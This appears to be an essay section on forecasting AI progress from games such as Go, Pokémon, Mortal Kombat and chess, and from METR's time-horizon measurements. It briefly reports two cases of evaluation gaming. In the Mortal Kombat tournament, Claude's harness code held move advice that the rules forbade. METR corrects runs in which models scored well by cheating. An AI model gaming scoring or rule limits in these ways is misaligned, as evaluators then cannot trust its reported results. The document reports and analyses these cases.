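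When a program loses, it matters whether the weakness comes from an unfinished training run or from the method. In 2014 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out thousands of partly random games from the position it leads to and counting the wins. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the method had brought dramatic gains from around 2005 but that progress had since slowed. The programs played about as well as a very strong amateur, and one of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional with a four-stone head start.

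This weakness came mostly from the method. AlphaGo's move-choosing network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the best of these programs, which simulated 100,000 games for every move. DeepMind (2017) later rated Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and the first AlphaGo at about 3,100. Closing such a gap with faster computers alone would probably have taken many years. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added deep neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

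By contrast, AlphaGo was still in development in October 2015. Its method was new, and its developers had the money to enlarge the networks and repeat the training. Professionals saw that it was clearly weaker than Lee Sedol, as Go programs had been for decades, but this time the weakness was a much poorer guide to how well the program would play a few months later.

In practice, the line between scaling up a method and changing it is not sharp, since DeepMind changed part of the training method as well as the scale before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. When a method stalls, the present programs are unlikely to go on to win by continuing as they are, and nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Another team may still find a better method, so the stall does not set a limit for the field.

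### The ten-year forecasts for Go

Before AlphaGo, many people thought a computer victory in Go was about ten years away. This is now a standard example of experts underestimating AI, but the forecasts varied more than is usually told.

In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited a 2000 survey of computer games by Schaeffer, a 2002 review of computer Go by Martin Müller and a 2014 *Wired* article by Alan Levinovitz. AlphaGo beat Fan in 2015, so a forecast of at least ten years was correct in 2000 and 2002 but wrong in 2014.

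The *Wired* article followed Rémi Coulom, the French researcher who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, at a tournament in Tokyo. He suggested that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top professional without a handicap, but added that he did not like making predictions. He based his estimate on experience with the leading programs, which still needed a head start of several stones. After AlphaGo's win became public, Coulom said in a press report that Guess quotes that it had happened faster than he thought. David Fotland, who had written another well-known Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in a second *Scientific American* article.

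Müller and Schaeffer were more careful in 2014, when they and Kishimoto predicted only that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. They expected this to come from adding a little more Go knowledge to the existing search method. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan, had the impression that Go players generally expected programs to take "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. He didn't explain what that expectation was based on.

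The forecasts also differed in whether they meant the first win over any professional or a win over the world's best player. AlphaGo reached these milestones within five months of each other, so the distinction made little difference in Go, but the gap in chess had been much longer.

Some of the doubts were more reasonable than they look, because DeepMind kept its progress secret. According to the report that Guess quotes, leading experts outside Google questioned in January 2016 whether a breakthrough could come soon. They were extrapolating from the programs they knew about. AlphaGo had beaten Fan three months earlier, but DeepMind had not announced it, and even Manning had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before he learned what he would be refereeing.

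Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was much more optimistic. In 2007 he complained that "the best Go programs still can't beat good human players", according to Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*, but he predicted that a machine could reach world-champion level within ten years. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie just before the ten years were up. But Hsu had expected the machine to win as Deep Blue had, by searching enormous numbers of positions. In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

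## General-purpose AI models that play games

Developers built nearly all the systems described so far to play a single game. Since 2025, people have also been testing general-purpose models on games. These are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, trained mostly on text and images. People mainly use them for writing, programming and research. The training data usually includes a great deal about any famous game, but the model may never have practised playing it.

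OpenAI Five's progress curve connected versions of one system that trained on Dota 2 throughout. A general-purpose model often has no self-play run on the game, so its curve connects successive releases, which can differ in size, training data and training method. The slope shows how quickly a company's models get better at the game, often as a by-product of other work. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed, so a model that loses won't catch up by playing more, and a forecast has to be about its successors.

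Language models also need a harness to play games, because they take in text or images and mostly produce text. The harness is software that gives the model the state of the game, keeps its notes and turns its answers into moves, so a result measures the model and the harness together.

### Pokémon

In the original Pokémon games, Red and Blue, the player explores a large world, collects creatures to use in battle, and must win eight badges before facing the final opponents. There is no rating, so observers look at how far a model gets and how long it takes.

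Anthropic drew attention to the test in February 2025, when it announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges. Claude 3.0 Sonnet, released a year earlier, never got out of the house where the game begins. Google's and OpenAI's models later finished the game on public livestreams run by independent developers.

| Model | Result | Time taken | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges in Red | Tens of thousands of actions | Screenshots, simple notes, button commands |
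| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Finished Blue | 813 hours | Data from the game's memory, a map, helper models for routes and puzzles |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Finished Blue | About 406 hours | The finished version of the same harness |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Finished Red | 18,184 steps | Screenshots and data from the game's memory |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Finished Red | 6,470 steps | Screenshots and data from the game's memory |

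Gemini's lead over Claude in the table does not establish that it was far better at Pokémon, because Claude had to work out where it was from a picture, while Gemini also received a text map of the places it had visited. Joel Zhang, who ran the Gemini project, asked viewers not to treat Gemini's run as a benchmark for this reason. Steps and hours are not comparable either, since one harness may count a single button press as a step while another counts a whole walk across town.

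Gemini's two runs show that a change in the harness can look like a better model to someone who sees only the times. The second run took half as long as the first, though both used the same generation of Gemini. Zhang was still changing the harness during the first run and left it alone during the second, which probably explains much of the difference, though luck can also matter in a game this long.

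The fall from o3 to GPT-5 is better evidence about the models, because the same developer ran both. Running each model with each harness would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Suppose an old model with an old harness needs 800 hours and a new model with a new harness needs 200. If the old model needs 400 hours with the new harness, then the new harness halves the time and the new model halves it again. If the old model still needs 800 hours, the new harness does nothing for it, and the gain comes from the new model, perhaps because it makes better use of the new harness. Few people run this comparison because long runs are expensive.

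### A dispute over who chose the moves

Referees had to decide what counted as the model and what counted as the harness in a fighting-game tournament that the YouTube channel Bears Gaming Den staged in 2026. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 played GPT-6.2 Astra at Mortal Kombat II. The game paused five times for every second of play. At each pause, both models received the same screenshot, with each fighter's health and position, and had up to 20 seconds to choose their button presses for the next fifth of a second. A minute of fighting could therefore take 100 minutes.

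Each model wrote its own harness, the program that described the fight and pressed the buttons. Each won one practice game, and both could then study the recordings without a time limit. GPT ended its preparation after about 20 minutes. Claude took about twice as long and found, among other faults, that one of its uppercuts had never worked because the game requires seven frames of crouching first. Neither model's parameters changed during this time. The models improved their harnesses instead, so writing a good harness was one of the skills tested in this case.

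The rules allowed code to report facts and press buttons, but only the model could choose moves. During the finals, GPT's referee program flagged a line in Claude's code that advised the model to walk forward and throw an uppercut whenever its spear hit, a combination Claude had measured as very damaging. Claude's own referee agreed with the objection. The organiser replaced the advice with facts about the position and restarted the finals, and Claude won all six games.

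So Claude did not need the advice to win. Six wins in six games are still consistent with a true win rate as low as 54%, and both models ran at a low-effort setting. The ranking also may not hold in other games. Freedom Bunker notes that a month earlier, a team of GPT-6.1 Sol agents beat a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents six rounds to three in a Minecraft contest.

### Chess and the Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run a more regular competition, the Game Arena, which began with a chess tournament in August 2025. Illegal moves decided some of the early games. A language model writes its move as text and can name an illegal one, whereas an ordinary chess program is coded to consider only legal moves. The tournament allowed four attempts at each move. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, lost all four of its games to o3 within a few moves because it ran out of attempts.

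A model can lose many games because of rare illegal moves. If it fails to produce a legal move on 2% of its turns, it gets through a 40-move game 45% of the time (0.98^40). At 0.5%, it gets through 82% of the time. A successor that chooses equally good moves but follows the rules more reliably would therefore do much better, as would the same model with a harness that lists the legal moves. Forecasters need to know whether rule-following or the harness changed before they can attribute a jump in results to better chess.

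By February 2026 the Game Arena also included poker and Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden opponents through conversation. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in every ranking. These rankings compare language models with one another, so a model could lead them and still play far worse than a strong human.

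Queen, a chess model released in October 2026 by Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton, gives some idea of that distance. It joins a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The network processes the board position, and the language model turns the network's output into a move with reasons. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) lists the ratings.

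| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The network from the chess program | 2,987 |
| Queen, the two parts together | 2,697 |
| The language model without the network | 514 |

A human needs a rating of 2,500, among other things, to become a grandmaster, so Queen's rating is very high, though ratings from different pools are only roughly comparable. Without its chess network, Queen loses nearly all of that strength. Adding the language model to the network makes the system weaker. By the Elo formula, the network alone should score about 84% against the full system.

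The figure of 514 is rough because the language model lost all 32 of its games, which shows only that it was at least 365 points weaker than its opponents. Queen also has only 4 billion parameters, so its language model is a poor guide to how the largest general-purpose models play chess. Still, the ratings show that a headline about a "language model" may reveal little about which component is playing.

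### The Grok 5 challenge

Elon Musk's proposed match between xAI's Grok 5 and T1, the League of Legends champions, would be a much harder test. League of Legends is a five-against-five game much like Dota 2. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes Musk's post, which said that Grok could see no more through its camera than a person with normal eyesight would, and could react and click "no faster than human".

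Reports differ on what the speed limit means. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human speed, while IBTimes Australia took it to mean professional speed, a considerable advantage over the average. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, thought the limit might decide the match. He warned in NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* that without restrictions the match would be extremely dangerous for the star player Faker (Lee Sang-hyeok). Faker said the two sides would set a reaction limit, because a match against an AI that dodged everything instantly would be meaningless.

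T1, Faker's team, replied, "We are ready. Are you?" Sheep Esports reported that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, answered Musk with "Let's Discuss". At a news conference in December 2025, Faker granted that AI might have conquered chess but said, "I believe we can win the match next year." He pointed to hidden information, teamwork and the need to adapt during play. OpenAI Five faced all of these in Dota 2 and still beat the world champions, though in a restricted version of the game and after ten months of practice.

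Grok would lack some of OpenAI Five's advantages. OpenAI Five received the state of the game as data, so it didn't have to recognise anything on a screen. It was also a fairly small network that chose an action several times a second. Large language models are slower, which is why the Mortal Kombat tournament kept pausing the game, but a League of Legends match would continue while the model chose an action. xAI would probably need a faster component to handle the controls, and then the same dispute would arise over which part was playing.

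Musk also said that Grok 5 would learn the game by reading about it and experimenting. This would be a real test of a general-purpose model if Grok played only a few practice games. With millions of games of self-play, it would be closer to a repeat of OpenAI Five, and a win would be much weaker evidence of what Grok could learn elsewhere.

The match is well behind its original schedule. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for Grok 5. The model had still not been released in November, so a match before the end of the year is very unlikely. Players on the Korean server spread rumours about mysterious accounts with high win rates, but xAI never confirmed a connection. Outsiders therefore have no measurement of how well Grok plays the game or how fast it is improving.

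### How METR builds a curve without games

Most work has no opponent to measure a model against, so METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the time that humans need for a task instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

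1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It puts a model in a harness, which it first adjusts on a small separate set of tasks, and has the model attempt each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a good score by cheating, and correct them.
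4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the time at which that chance is 50%.
5. It plots this number against the model's release date.

The curve in step 4 has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with tasks as opponents. If b is 1, a task that takes ten times as long counts as an opponent rated 400 points higher, and a model with a horizon of two hours would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

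The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. It also averages over uneven results. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

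METR needed the new tasks because the latest models could do nearly all of the old ones. It had warned that this made measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Chess programs that are too strong for human opponents can still be tested against one another, but task designers have no similarly easy way to get harder tests.

METR's curve shows how fast time horizons are growing more reliably than how long they are. A lost match gives a rough idea of a model's current strength but not of its rate of improvement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as individual people differ. At the current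 pace, that is about four months of progress.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models are well past this range, so the finding mainly affects how we read the earlier part of the curve.

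METR does not try to estimate a ceiling. It has seen no slowdown, and it warns that small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when an S-shaped curve is fitted only to its rising part. S-shaped curves fitted to a single training run have the same problem.

### What carries over to other work

Like games, some programming and mathematics tasks suit this kind of training because they have clear results and allow unlimited practice. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer is right, and models have improved quickly at both. The same training is harder to apply when success is difficult to define or slow to appear.

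METR's November tests included some work of this second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few earlier results to compare these with, so we can't yet tell whether models are improving slowly at these tasks or just started improving late.

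Even METR's ordinary tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, partly because a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Competitive games are also scored automatically, but they have opponents, and one mistake can lose the game. A good result in League of Legends would therefore be evidence of some abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

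The best evidence on how far the progress curve applies outside games comes from companies' own work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents fail at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's best models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark curves badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but METR itself found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

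The slope carries over better, at least at these success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But Naam points out that at a stricter standard of 80% success, this length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's curve predicted.

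Progress also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. To predict when a model will be good at a particular job, a forecaster therefore needs at least two measurements from that job, because a strong result in a game or on a coding test doesn't establish the starting level.
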